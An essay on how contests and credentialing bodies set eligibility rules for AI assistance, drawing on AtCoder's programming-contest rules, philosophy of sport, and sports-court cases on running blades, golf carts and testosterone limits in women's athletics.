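# Fair eligibility rules for AI systems in human competitions and credentials

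## What eligibility rules are for

An eligibility rule determines who or what may enter a contest or hold a credential, and what help they may use. Sports federations have long written such rules about age, sex, weight, equipment and drugs, and sports tribunals have upheld some and suspended others, giving reasons for their decisions. Examination boards, licensing authorities, prize juries and the organisers of programming and mathematics contests now need rules about AI, because it can produce the code, essays, proofs and pictures they used to take as evidence of human skill.

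AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs online programming contests, lets entrants use AI in their code editor to finish a half-typed line in some contests but not others. Its short heuristic contests, where finding a perfect answer is impractical and the best score wins, allow it. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, in force from 29 August 2026, exempts certain completion features from a wider ban on generative AI in these contests. In AtCoder's Beginner, Regular and Grand Contests, which ask for exact solutions, using AI completion is cheating and entrants must switch it off.

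The code is identical in both cases, so the difference must lie in the contests. AtCoder reasons that completion features do little of the inventing and trial and error that its heuristic contests are meant to test. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement* gives a more practical reason for the rule in the other contests: nobody could draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable completions, and a very clever suggestion may appear without the programmer wanting it. The two rules therefore differ partly because of what each contest measures and partly because of what a referee can check. AtCoder also plans to split its long heuristic contests into a Human Only Division and a With AI Division, and only the second would allow a whole solution from a chatbot.

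### Entrant, aid and proof

Whoever runs a contest or issues a credential has three questions to answer about AI:

1. May an AI system be the entrant, that is, the party whose performance the organisers rank or certify?
2. How much AI help may a human entrant use?
3. How does anyone prove a breach?

Objections to machine entrants are often about what people want to watch. In the 2024 essay *When Robots Take the Field*, Cheng points out that spectators prefer human runners to cheetahs or cars, though both are faster, and argues that the years of training and the mistakes are part of the attraction. That is a decent reason for a basketball league to exclude robots, but a weaker one for a programming contest, which has hardly any spectators. As a compromise, organisers can run a separate track that ranks AI systems alongside the humans on the same or similar tasks.

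An aid is anything that helps an entrant perform: equipment, a substance, software or another person. Policies on AI aids vary widely. COMAP (2025), which runs mathematical modelling contests for students, asks teams to disclose every use of AI, even autocompletion. On the contest site Codeforces, *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (Mirzayanov, 2024) limited the use of AI models for solving problems during a round, including for people taking part out of competition. AtCoder (2025) aimed its ban at AI that substitutes for the contestant's own reasoning. Its exact-solution contests, which do not test the ability to read Japanese, still let entrants translate the problem statement with AI, provided they use a prompt that AtCoder prescribes.

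When an AI does nearly everything and a person just presses "submit", it is hard to tell whether the AI is an aid or the entrant, and the person's name on the entry shows only who submitted it. AtCoder faced this problem in its heuristic contests. In its *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, AtCoder welcomes AI as a support for human creativity but restricts one technique, in which a script has a model generate many candidate programs and then keeps the best. The company worried that people would contribute very little and computing power would decide the result.

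If nobody can prove violations, a ban puts the people who obey it at a disadvantage. Organisers therefore sometimes ban more than they object to, as AtCoder did with code completion, because a broad rule is easier to enforce than one that draws fine distinctions.

### Why forbid the efficient way

Outside a contest, forbidding the best available tool seems unreasonable. Nobody asks an accountant to add up by hand, for example. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits explained why games are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020), by John William Devine and Francisco Javier Lopez Frias, sets out his account in four parts.

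A game has a goal that a person could reach without playing, such as getting a ball into a hole, clearing a high-jump bar, or keeping an opponent on the floor for a count of ten. Suits called this the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin for play. The game's constitutive rules always forbid some means that would work better than the permitted ones. A golfer could drop the ball in by hand, a marathon runner could ride a bicycle, and a boxer could use a baseball bat. Forbidding these means creates the activity. Players also need what Suits called the lusory attitude, which is accepting the rules because there would be no game without them. His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

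In a programming contest, the pre-lusory goal (the result contestants try to achieve, described apart from the rules) is a working program. Asking a chatbot for one is like riding a bicycle in a footrace. The rule excludes AI because it is a more efficient way to reach the goal, so the fact that an AI would do it faster and better is not an argument for allowing it.

But Suits does not help rule-makers choose which obstacles to keep. Marathon runners wear shoes, and programmers use compilers, which do a lot of work that people once did by hand. To decide which difficulty a contest is about, a rule-maker needs some view of what the contest measures.

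Some critics of the account deny that the constitutive rules alone make a game what it is. Others argue that a person can break some rules and still be playing. This fits ordinary football, where a player may foul on purpose and accept the free kick. Suits, however, held that someone who means to cheat whenever nobody is looking is not playing, even if the chance never comes. A tribunal can make little use of this view because it has to rule on what somebody did.

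Taken literally, the lusory attitude would also exclude machines from all games, because a chess program that makes only legal moves follows the rules without accepting them for the sake of the game. Yet Devine and Lopez Frias count computers among the possible players of chess and card games, where it doesn't matter how the moves are physically made. Organisers can reasonably leave open whether a program really plays chess, since what they need to know is whether its results are meaningful, and in chess they are.

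### Which advantages are unfair

Entrants to a contest are unequal, and Sigmund Loland, a Norwegian philosopher of sport, has the best-known account of which inequalities a fair contest should remove. *Caster Semenya, athlete classification, and fair equality of opportunity in sport* starts from the purpose of competition, which is to measure, compare and rank performances as the rules define them. Loland divides inequalities between athletes into two kinds. Stable inequalities, such as age, sex and body size, are ones athletes cannot significantly control. Dynamic inequalities, such as strength, speed, endurance and tactical skill, respond to training. He argues that dynamic inequalities should count, but that where a stable inequality has a significant and systematic effect on performance, organisers should remove that effect, usually by sorting athletes into classes. He uses the same reasoning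 to explain why runners cover equal distances on the same surface and sailors race in standardised boats.

In *How world sport got into a mess over trans athletes*, Jon Pike, a philosopher at the Open University, starts from a sport's existing categories and distinguishes competition advantages from category advantages. A competition advantage is one that is meant to affect the result, such as skill, tactics or the swimmer Michael Phelps's wingspan. A category advantage is one that a category exists to exclude, such as adult strength in an under-15 race or a motor in a road-cycling race. A sport may reclassify an advantage, but while the category stands, it cannot allow an excluded advantage because it is small. A lopsided result does not show that a race was unfair, since Usain Bolt won fair races by wide margins. A cyclist with a hidden motor has cheated even if she comes last.

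Loland's and Pike's accounts agree about boxing but disagree about basketball. Loland wants weight classes in boxing because body size is a stable inequality with a large effect. On Pike's account, a heavy boxer has no place in a lighter class, however badly he fights, because the class exists to exclude his weight. Height is also a very stable inequality with an obvious effect in basketball, so Loland suggests height classes there, and in volleyball and high jumping too. On Pike's account, a tall basketball player has done nothing unfair and gained no unfair advantage, because the sport has no height category and height is therefore like Phelps's wingspan. Basketball could create a height category, but until it does, nobody has grounds to complain about a player's height.

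Almost no basketball fans think that tall players win unfairly, which counts against Loland's view, at least as a description of elite sport. Boxing's weight classes also support his view less than they seem to. In *Fair Equality of Opportunity, Luck Egalitarianism and Categories in Sport*, Binney (2025) asks why weight should count as stable when athletes partly control it, while squat strength counts as dynamic although every athlete hits a ceiling that training cannot raise. Loland has answered that a sport which corrected for every unearned difference would end up with one athlete per class. Binney replies that organisers could group athletes by overall potential, for example by putting 50-year-old male sprinters with 25-year-old female ones. Championship sport doesn't attempt this, and Binney infers that its aim was never to cancel luck.

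Binney also thinks Loland has misread his main source, the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and ambition have the same prospects, whatever their social background, and it leaves the talented free to profit from their talent. Loland's principle is closer to luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Binney thinks this principle is better suited to a handicap contest, which evens out the field, than to a championship, which is meant to find the best competitor.

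Pike's account is also incomplete. An organiser can use it to work out what follows from having a category, but not to choose which categories to have. In *The logic of categorisation in sport* (2021), Parry and Martínková base that choice on a value judgement. They say categories exist because people think it desirable to protect some groups, for the sake of inclusion and fairness. Binney proposes that each category corresponds to a question people find interesting, such as how fast a woman can run 100 metres.

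Both accounts help with rules about AI. AtCoder's planned Human Only Division is a category in Pike's sense. It tests how well a person can do alone, which people evidently still care about, and it exists to exclude the advantage of AI help. An entrant who uses a chatbot therefore breaks the rule whether they win or finish 400th. Loland's account is more useful inside the With AI Division. If one entrant can afford a hundred times the computing power of another, he would treat that like a faster boat, and standardise it or cap it. Pike's distinction would permit the same cap but gives no reason to adopt it.

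### Contests and credentials

All of this concerns contests, which rank entrants against one another. A credential, such as a degree, certificate or licence, records what its holder can do. Its issuer vouches for that ability to people who did not see the examination, such as patients, employers and passengers. An examining board can fail every candidate, and sometimes should, whereas a contest always produces a winner, even from a weak field.

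Suits's reasoning does not apply to credentials. A patient wants to get well and does not care whether the surgeon overcomes unnecessary obstacles. Weight classes make no sense here either, because somebody in a burning building needs a rescuer who can carry them out, whatever the rescuer weighs. Binney observes that what matters for each fire service applicant is whether that person can do the job, and that an uneven mix of recruits is not in itself a sign of unfairness.

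So a ban on AI in an examination needs a different defence from a ban in a contest, and the defence depends on what the certificate is meant to show. If it is meant to show that the holder can diagnose a patient unaided, because the software may be down or wrong, then help from AI makes the certificate false. If the holder will always work with the software, a ban makes the examination a worse guide to how well they will do the job. Cheating in a contest harms the other entrants, who know they were competing and can protest, while cheating in a licensing examination endangers members of the public who may never find out.

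Many institutions run a contest and grant a credential at the same time. A university that admits the top 200 candidates from an entrance examination runs a contest whose prize is a credential. A contest rating listed on a job application also serves as a credential, whether or not the organisers intended it to.

### The vocabulary of proof

Suppose the organisers of a human-only contest accuse an entrant of pasting in a chatbot's solution, and the entrant denies it. The *burden of proof* is the duty to prove a disputed fact, and whoever bears it loses the point if there isn't enough evidence. Some cheats will go unpunished if the organisers bear it, while an honest person who kept no drafts may lose if the entrant does. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. "More likely than not" (also called the balance of probabilities) is a fairly low standard, well below the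 one criminal courts use. World Athletics, the sport's international federation, uses it to decide whether running blades and other mechanical aids give an athlete an overall advantage.

Disputes about advantage also need a *comparator*, the real or imagined performance used as a baseline for the alleged gain. For a runner on blades, the comparator might be the other runners or the same runner with two biological legs, and a sports court's choice between them can largely decide the case. For a programmer with an AI assistant, it might be the same programmer working alone.

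Rule-makers can seldom measure the thing they care about, so they measure a *proxy*, a trait that stands in for it. England's Rugby Football Union drafted limits of 170 cm and 90 kg for trans women who wanted to play in the women's game. *Fair Game* (Pike, Hilton and Howe, 2021) called the limits arbitrary because no research showed that exceeding either one made a trans woman more dangerous. Pike, Hilton and Howe oppose admission at any size, but it is fair to ask for evidence for any proxy. Organisers who want to know who did the thinking behind an entry may use an AI detector, software that estimates whether a machine made a text or image. Its score is also a proxy, because the software measures patterns in the finished work.

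A test that relies on a proxy will produce some *false positives*, honest entrants whom it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged entrant cheated also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all tested entrants who broke the rule. When cheating is rare, even a test with a low error rate can flag more honest people than cheats, so an organiser cannot work out that chance from the error rate alone.

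## Running blades and a golf cart: when an aid gives an unfair advantage

When an athlete challenges an international federation's eligibility rule, the dispute usually ends at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland. CTV News' *Amputee runner wins right to compete for Games* calls it world sport's highest tribunal. CAS has authority over these disputes because the federations' rules refer them there. Three arbitrators hear the evidence from the beginning and may replace the federation's decision with their own.

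The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) has ruled on two sprinters who had no legs below the knee and ran the 400 metres on carbon-fibre blades. Both cases were against the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF), now called World Athletics. Oscar Pistorius of South Africa won in 2008 because the IAAF's tests had covered only part of the race. Blake Leeper of the United States lost in 2020, in *Blake Leeper v. International Association of Athletics Federations*, because his particular blades made him too tall. The arbitrators did not rule in either case on whether blades in general are fair.

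### Pistorius and the start of the race

In 2007 the IAAF banned "any technical device that incorporates springs, wheels or any other element" giving its user an advantage over an athlete without one. It then had Pistorius tested in Cologne alongside able-bodied runners. Following the IAAF's instructions, the scientists studied his sprinting movement and measured his oxygen intake and blood lactate in a simulated 400 m race (McArdle, 2016). Pistorius used about 25% less oxygen than the other runners while finishing in about the same time. The IAAF also concluded that his blades had a mechanical advantage of more than 30% over a healthy human ankle. It banned him on 14 January 2008.

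These are large numbers, but none of the arbitrators found them persuasive. The panel reasoned that a device that brings its user more disadvantages than advantages does not give him an advantage over other athletes. The IAAF therefore had to prove a net advantage over the whole 400 m. Its tests had left out the start and the acceleration after it, where a runner without calf muscles or ankles does worst. The IAAF already knew that Pistorius, unusually, started slowly and ran faster in the second half, when the others were tiring. The panel thought IAAF officials must have realised that testing him only at speed would give a distorted picture.

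Pistorius had also presented evidence from a team of six scientists, who found that his body responded to running much as other runners' bodies did and that he tired at the same rate.

The IAAF also mishandled the vote on his ban. Before its Council had finished voting, officials told journalists that the IAAF would ban him, and it counted abstentions as votes in favour. The panel criticised this conduct, but the faults did not decide the appeal because the arbitrators were hearing the evidence afresh.

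The panel said that its ruling had "absolutely no application to any other athlete, or other type of prosthetic limb". It found that the IAAF had failed to prove an advantage, not that none existed. Pistorius also still had to qualify for the Olympics. According to Play the Game's *Pistorius appeal successful against IAAF ban*, his best time was 46.33 seconds and the qualifying standard was 45.55. He reached the Games in 2012.

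His scientists soon disagreed about what their data meant. In a 2009 paper they reported that Pistorius swung his legs forward about 17% faster than the average for six 100 m record holders, though his top speed was 10% lower than theirs. Peter Weyand and Matthew Bundle thought this showed beyond reasonable doubt that light blades gave him an advantage. Hugh Herr and Alena Grabowski thought the data were inconclusive, or that he might even be at a disadvantage. The IAAF later complained that the 2008 panel had never seen the leg-swing data. When Leeper's case came to CAS, Weyand and Bundle testified for the federation, and Herr and Grabowski testified for Leeper.

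### The rule Leeper had to satisfy

In 2015 the German athletics federation asked the IAAF to list amputees' results separately. Markus Rehm, a German long jumper with one artificial leg, had won with a jump that would also have taken gold at the two previous Olympics. The IAAF kept open the possibility that amputees could compete on equal terms, but shifted the burden of proof to the athlete. Its new rule banned any mechanical aid unless the athlete could establish, on the balance of probabilities, that it gave no "overall competitive advantage over an athlete not using such aid".

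Rehm's case shows how much depends on the burden of proof. He commissioned a study, and its experts could not say whether his artificial leg gave him an overall advantage. That result would have let him compete under the approach CAS took in Pistorius's case, but it kept him out under the new rule, and he accepted this.

Leeper was born without most of his calf muscles, shin bones and feet, and surgeons amputated what remained when he was four. In June 2018 he ran 400 m in 44.42 seconds in Prague, 0.48 seconds faster than the qualifying standard for the next Olympics. Within weeks he heard that the IAAF had refused to recognise his times. He wrote to ask which tests he should take, what benchmarks he had to meet and who would judge the results. The IAAF took eight months to send him a procedure, which it had asked researchers at the University of Queensland to write.

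Grabowski and two colleagues tested him at the University of Colorado Boulder. They measured his starts, top speed, running on bends, oxygen use and endurance, and concluded that he would be 1.81 seconds faster over 400 m with biological legs. The IAAF rejected his application in February 2020, and he appealed.

### Choosing the comparator

Before weighing any science, the panel had to decide which athlete to use as the comparison when judging an "overall competitive advantage". The rule's wording, "an athlete not using such aid", did not specify one. The Court of Arbitration for Sport considered the possible comparisons in paragraphs 304 to 313 of the award.

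The panel first considered comparing an athlete who uses an aid with the best athlete in the world. It called the result absurd, because anyone could then use any performance-enhancing aid as long as they stayed slower than the champion. A mediocre runner, for example, could wear motorised boots.

The panel also rejected comparing Leeper with himself trying to run on his stumps, without blades. By that standard, almost any artificial leg would count as an advantage, and the rule would automatically shut out every amputee, whatever times they ran.

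Leeper's lawyers wanted to compare him with "other elite athletes", the people he would race against. The arbitrators asked whether this meant that he had no advantage unless he was faster than all of them. His lawyers did not answer directly and could not clearly explain how the comparison would work. The arbitrators could not think of a principled way to choose one able-bodied runner, real or imaginary, to represent the rest.

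The panel was left with the comparison the IAAF had proposed, between Leeper's 400 m performance on his blades and his likely performance had he been born with intact legs. Under this test, an aid may make up for a disability, but it fails if it makes the athlete better than he would have been without the disability, even if he finishes last.

This test is sensible, but it is hard to find in the wording of the rule. The IAAF admitted some tension between its reading and its own text. The panel had said that it should resolve doubtful wording against the drafter, but it then adopted the IAAF's interpretation because it considered the others unworkable. An athlete reading the rule in 2018 could hardly have guessed that he would be compared with a hypothetical version of himself.

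The answer also depends on the individual. Two amputees could run identical times on identical blades and get different rulings because one has the torso of a taller man. It is also easier to estimate how fast some athletes would have run on biological legs than others. A sprinter who loses his legs at 25 has old race results, but Leeper had never run on biological legs. The panel accepted that his hypothetical time was a matter of "informed estimation".

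### Why the federation had to prove its case

Leeper argued that the IAAF could not lawfully make him prove that he had no advantage, and the panel agreed. The rule applied equally to any athlete who wanted to use a mechanical aid, but almost nobody except disabled athletes needs one, so the panel found it indirectly discriminatory. It therefore required the IAAF to show that the rule was a necessary, reasonable and proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Earlier panels had required the same when Dutee Chand and Caster Semenya challenged the rules for women's events.

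The aim was legitimate. Leeper's lawyers cited minutes of IAAF meetings as evidence that the federation had set out to exclude amputees. The panel read the minutes and disagreed, though it found that disabled athletes' interests had been "at best, a secondary consideration".

The IAAF said it was fair to ask anyone who wants an exception to justify it. It compared this to medical exemptions from doping rules, where athletes have to prove a similar point, and the panel agreed that the two were somewhat alike. The IAAF also argued that the athlete controls the evidence. But a federation can get race results itself, and if an athlete refused reasonable tests, a panel could hold the refusal against him.

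The panel weighed this against the difficulty and expense of proving that blades give no advantage. An amputee would need to measure his acceleration, top speed, endurance and much else, and estimate how each would differ if he had legs. The Queensland researchers suggested that Leeper should have recruited Olympic-level runners, fitted them with a device that mimicked his blades, let them train on it and then compared their times with and without it. He would apparently have had to organise and pay for all this himself. The rule would therefore exclude many athletes who gained nothing from their blades but could never afford to prove it.

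The panel was also struck that the IAAF's rules had a procedure for new running shoes but none for blades. A runner sent in a new shoe's specifications, and if the federation wanted to examine the shoe further, it tried to finish within 30 days. The IAAF took more than seven months over Leeper's application and then skipped the last step of its own process, a decision by its Council. Its general rule on "any technology or appliance" put the burden of proof on the federation, and nobody could explain why disabled athletes had to bear that burden for their equipment.

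The panel struck out the words that placed the burden of proof on the athlete. The IAAF now had to prove that the blades more likely than not gave Leeper an overall advantage, and he would get the benefit of any real doubt.

### Why Leeper still lost

Grabowski's figure of 1.81 seconds had two parts. She calculated that Leeper lost 1.41 seconds in the first 100 m, because he could not push off with his ankles, and 0.40 seconds on the second bend, because J-shaped blades twist when a runner leans inwards. His best time was 44.38 seconds, so the panel did the subtraction:

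44.38 − 1.81 = 42.57 seconds

No one had ever run 400 m that fast, and the world record was almost half a second slower. The same reasoning would cut Leeper's best 100 m time from 10.91 seconds to 9.50, which would also have been a world record. If Grabowski was right, Leeper would have been the fastest sprinter in history without his disability. The panel thought it more likely that the blades helped him in other parts of the race.

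The inference was fair but a little harsh on Grabowski, who had warned that no published model reliably predicts 400 m times. Her figure of 1.81 seconds also assumed that the different parts of the race do not affect one another. They do, because a runner who starts gently has more energy left at the end. Still, the figure was central to Leeper's scientific case.

The table compares Leeper's race in Prague with the average for the able-bodied finalists at the 2017 World Championships to show where the time might have come from.

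| Part of the race | Leeper | Finalists' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 m | 11.92 s | 11.01 s | +0.91 s |
| Second 100 m | 10.32 s | 10.07 s | +0.25 s |
| Third 100 m | 10.84 s | 11.02 s | −0.18 s |
| Last 100 m | 11.32 s | 12.57 s | −1.25 s |

Leeper lost more than a second to the finalists in the first half and made it all up in the second. Grabowski attributed the fast finish to pacing. Edwin Moses, who twice won Olympic gold in the 400 m hurdles, testified that running the second half faster than the first is "almost unheard of" among elite 400 m runners. One race is weak evidence, and the finalists ran on a different track on a different day. The bend still poses a problem for Grabowski, because it falls in the third 100 m, where Leeper was supposed to lose 0.40 seconds but gained ground.

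The IAAF's explanation was Leeper's height. Paralympic athletics sets a maximum allowable standing height for double amputees on blades, using a formula that estimates from the rest of the body how tall the athlete would have been with biological legs. Leeper raced at 189.2 cm, and his limit under the current formula was 174.4 cm. The limit did not apply in IAAF races, and Leeper's side pointed out that nobody measures able-bodied runners, some of whom are taller than he is. The panel used the formula only as evidence of how tall he would have been. A naturally tall runner's height is an ordinary competition advantage in Jon Pike's sense, but Leeper's height depended on the length of his blades.

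Longer legs help only if they make a runner faster, and the experts disagreed about that. They did agree on the underlying physics:

speed = step frequency × contact length × (average vertical force on the ground ÷ body weight)

Contact length is the distance the body travels while one foot is on the ground, and it is close to the length of the leg. Weyand and Bundle calculated that proportionate legs for Leeper would be 92 cm long instead of 107 cm, or 14% shorter. If nothing else in the formula changed, his top speed would also fall by 14%, from 11.4 to 9.8 metres per second. They estimated that his 400 m time would rise by about eight seconds.

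Grabowski and Herr answered that other things do change, since a runner on shorter blades may take quicker steps and lose no speed. They relied on a 2020 study by Grabowski's own group, which tested five double amputees at different blade heights and found no statistically significant effect on top speed. The panel gave the study little weight. With only five runners, a study can easily miss a real effect, and this one had varied the model and stiffness of the blades as well as their height. On their usual blades, four of the five ran fastest when the blades were 2 or 4 cm longer than normal. The panel also accepted the argument that length must make some difference, because otherwise Leeper would run the same time on the shortest and the tallest blades he could use.

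That argument shows that length must matter at some point, but not that 15 cm saves eight seconds. The 15 cm was also uncertain. Leeper said that he stood between 5 ft 11 in and 6 ft (180 to 183 cm) when flat-footed, and was taller only on the equivalent of tiptoe, which would reduce the excess to 6 to 9 cm. Weyand told the panel that this did not change his conclusion. He and Bundle had separately estimated that shortening the legs by 7 cm would slow Leeper by 3.9 seconds, still more than twice the disadvantage Grabowski claimed. The panel's own estimate was only "several seconds".

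Leeper's coach had some grounds for saying that training explained Leeper's improvement. Leeper had raced at the same height since 2011, and he cut his time from 50.14 to 44.38 seconds between 2012 and 2019. But this argument does not help him under the panel's test, because the imaginary Leeper with biological legs would have trained just as hard.

The panel also relied on how many double amputees run 400 m very fast. It accepted that six had beaten the times of 97.8% of elite runners. But it seems to have misread one of the figures. In summarizing the IAAF's case, it counted 29 double amputees in the rankings, nine of them with times under 50 seconds, but in its own reasoning it put all 29 under 50 seconds. Six such fast runners from so small a population is still remarkable, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the panel supposed.

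The panel gave Leeper the benefit of almost every doubt about his disadvantages. The evidence on bends was mixed, so the panel allowed him up to the full 0.40 seconds. For the start, it allowed between 0.5 and 1.41 seconds, the two sides' estimates. The several seconds he gained from height outweighed these disadvantages combined. The ruling covers his particular blades in the 400 m at the Olympics and the World Athletics Series, but not how he would perform on shorter ones.

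After the ruling, his lawyers said that the height formula was racially biased because the people measured to produce it included no Black people. The charge deserved an answer, since Leeper is Black and limb proportions do vary between populations. The award contains no argument about race. The closest thing to one was Grabowski's statement that nobody could rely on the formula without knowing whether it rested on "a proper sample population". The Queensland researchers replied that the formula was accurate, with an average error of 0.2 cm, and the panel said that it had left a generous margin for the diversity of human bodies. But a small average error doesn't show that the formula is accurate for a group that may be missing from the sample. There was also reason to be wary of such formulas, because they could change substantially. When Leeper began running at 189.2 cm in 2011, that was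 his limit, but a new formula in 2018 lowered it by almost 15 cm. Still, bias would change the outcome of his case only if it accounted for most of the gap between his running height and the new limit.

### A golf cart and the nature of golf

In a similar American case, the burden of proof was on the organiser. Casey Martin was a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder that made walking extremely painful, according to the Federalist Society's *PGA Tour v. Martin*. The PGA Tour, which runs the main professional tournaments in the United States, required players to walk the course. In 1997 Martin sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act for permission to ride in a cart. The Act requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable modifications for disabled customers unless they can show that a modification would "fundamentally alter" what they offer.

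The U.S. Supreme Court (2001) treated professional golfers as customers because they paid $3,000 for the chance to compete in the PGA Tour's qualifying school. It ruled for Martin by seven votes to two.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *PGA TOUR, INC. v. MARTIN* (2001), Justice John Paul Stevens described two ways a change might fundamentally alter a competition. It might alter an aspect of the game so essential that the change would be unacceptable even if everyone benefited equally, as doubling the width of the hole might. Or a minor change might give the disabled player an advantage over the others.

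Stevens thought that a cart did neither, because the essence of golf was making shots and the PGA Tour itself allowed carts in some of its events. The Tour replied that walking tires players, which affects their shots. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Lets Disabled Golfer Martin Use Cart* (2001), the court accepted that walking adds some fatigue but found that Martin "easily endures greater fatigue" than his rivals. Even with a cart, he had to walk some of the way, in pain. The decision overruled a 2000 appeal court ruling, in the case of another golfer, Ford Olinger, that dropping the walking rule would change the nature of the competition (Wisconsin Law Journal, *PGA Tour Inc. v. Martin*, 2001).

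The Supreme Court compared Martin with the other players, a comparison the Leeper panel rejected. The Court could do this because it looked only at fatigue, which clearly affected Martin more than everyone else. It did not have to work out how many strokes a healthy Martin would have needed. He would probably also have passed the Leeper test, since it is hard to believe that a man in constant pain plays better in a cart than he would on two good legs.

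Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented. He thought the majority was showing "benevolent compassion" which the law gave it no power to impose. His deeper objection was to the idea of an essential rule. A game has no purpose except amusement, he argued, so all its rules are arbitrary and none is essential. Only tradition and a governing body's decision make a golf course 18 holes long or a basketball hoop ten feet high. If the PGA Tour said its kind of golf included walking, no judge could say it was wrong. He predicted that the parents of a child with attention deficit disorder would sue to get him a fourth strike in baseball.

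Bernard Suits would have agreed with Scalia that the obstacles in a game are unnecessary, but on his account the rules create the game, so some of them must be essential to it, even if they were first chosen arbitrarily. It is hard to tell those rules from the ones about clothing or carts, and Scalia was right that dictionaries and statutes do not help much. Stevens had better evidence in the PGA Tour's own conduct. The Tour let some of its competitors ride, which made it hard to argue that walking is essential to golf. When an organiser has been consistent, a court has less evidence to work with and Scalia's objection is stronger.

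### An aid that does the whole task

Herr stressed in Leeper's case that running blades have no motor, sensor or muscle, and cannot release more energy than the runner puts into them. Even with blades 15 cm too long, Leeper's hips, thighs and lungs powered his running. The panel could therefore treat his time as his own performance plus whatever the blades added, and ask how much that was.

The Leeper comparator gives unreasonable results when an aid does everything. Suppose two programmers have injured their hands and cannot type, and both want to use a chatbot in a contest. Without the injury, one would have come third and the other 900th. Each pastes in the problem and submits whatever program comes back, and the two programs are identical and good enough for 50th place. Under the comparator, the stronger programmer has no overall advantage, since she would have done better with working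 hands. The weaker one has a large advantage and must be excluded. Neither of them did any programming, yet the test would let the stronger one in because of a talent she never used.

Speech-recognition software would not cause this problem. Both programmers would dictate their own code, and the organisers could ask whether dictation did more than replace their hands, as the panel did with Leeper.

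The first part of Stevens's test works better for the chatbot. Organisers can judge whether the aid removes what the contest is about without estimating how well anybody would have done. But they must have decided what the contest is about and run it accordingly. If a programming contest already lets able-bodied entrants submit a chatbot's solutions, its organisers will find it hard to tell somebody with injured hands that writing the code is essential.

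## The women's category in athletics: drawing a boundary and testing for it

Athletics separates men and women because the best men outperform the best women by 10 to 12%. Almost 3,000 men have beaten the best time of Caster Semenya, the South African who won the Olympic 800 m in 2012 and 2016. If everyone raced together, almost no women would reach championship finals.

A category that protects one group has to exclude other people, so somebody must decide who belongs in it. This is easy for nearly every athlete, because her legal sex, chromosomes and hormones match. But some athletes with a difference of sex development (DSD), a condition in which the body does not develop in the usual male or female pattern, are legally women and have the XY chromosomes typical of men and testosterone in the male range.

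A federation would like to know how much faster male-type development has made an athlete, but it can't measure that, because it would need an imaginary comparator like the one in Blake Leeper's case, the same woman with a different body. It therefore measures a proxy, taken from the chain of causes that links genes to performance. A gene called SRY, normally found on the Y chromosome, starts the growth of testes, which make testosterone. If the body's cells respond to the hormone, muscle and haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) increase, and the athlete runs faster. A gene test is simple and its result is permanent, but the later steps don't always follow from the gene. Testosterone is closer to performance in the chain, but its level fluctuates, and a doctor still has to judge whether the body has responded to it.

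### Dutee Chand and the size of the advantage

In June 2014, people at a national championship complained about the appearance of Dutee Chand, an 18-year-old Indian sprinter. According to her account in the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Dutee Chand v. Athletics Federation of India (AFI)* (2015), an official asked her to take a "routine doping test", but she got an ultrasound scan instead. The Indian federation said she had complained of abdominal pain. The Sports Authority of India, a government body, then took blood, analysed her chromosomes and sent her for an MRI scan and a gynaecological examination. In mid-July it told her that her "male hormone" levels were too high. Two days later its director-general announced that a woman athlete had taken a gender test, and newspapers were soon writing about Chand.

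The IAAF's rule at the time barred a woman whose natural testosterone reached 10 nanomoles per litre of blood (nmol/L), around the bottom of the male range, if her body responded to the hormone. She could return by lowering her testosterone.

Nobody disputed that the rule discriminated, since it applied only to women and only to those with a particular natural trait. The IAAF therefore had to justify it as a necessary and proportionate way to reach a legitimate goal, as it later had to in Leeper's case. A rule is necessary if the organiser cannot reach the goal without it, and proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive for what it achieves. Chand accepted that fair competition was a legitimate goal.

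The panel accepted that testosterone was the best indicator of the performance gap between men and women, but it also wanted to know how much women with Chand's condition gained from it, and the IAAF had no study of this. One of the IAAF's experts, Stéphane Bermon, estimated from experience and unpublished data that a woman with 15 nmol/L would perform about 3% better than a woman with 1.5 nmol/L. The panel reasoned that a 10% difference certainly justifies separate categories but a 1% difference may not, because coaching, nutrition and other genes also affect results. The IAAF had not shown that the true figure was closer to 12% than to 1% or 3%. In July 2015 the panel suspended the rule for up to two years and invited the IAAF to submit evidence of the size of the advantage.

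Chand also argued that the rule amounted to a doping sanction for a hormone her own body made. The panel rejected this because an eligibility rule is not a punishment and involves no accusation of misconduct. The distinction is also useful outside athletics, since someone who uses a chatbot in a human-only programming contest has chosen to break a rule, whereas Chand had done nothing wrong.

### Semenya and a narrower rule

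The IAAF withdrew the rule in 2018 and wrote a narrower one, which halved the limit to 5 nmol/L and applied to eight track events, from 400 m to the mile. Most women with XX chromosomes have between 0.06 and 1.68 nmol/L, and the IAAF set the limit higher to allow for those with polycystic ovary syndrome, which raises testosterone. The new rule covered only women with certain DSDs whose bodies responded to testosterone, which in practice meant women with XY chromosomes. It did not affect Chand, so her case ended, but Semenya would need medication to keep racing over 800 m.

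Caster Semenya and South Africa's athletics federation challenged the rule at the Court of Arbitration for Sport. In *Mokgadi Caster Semenya v. International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF)* (2019), the panel found that the rule discriminated, but two of the three arbitrators held that it was necessary, reasonable and proportionate.

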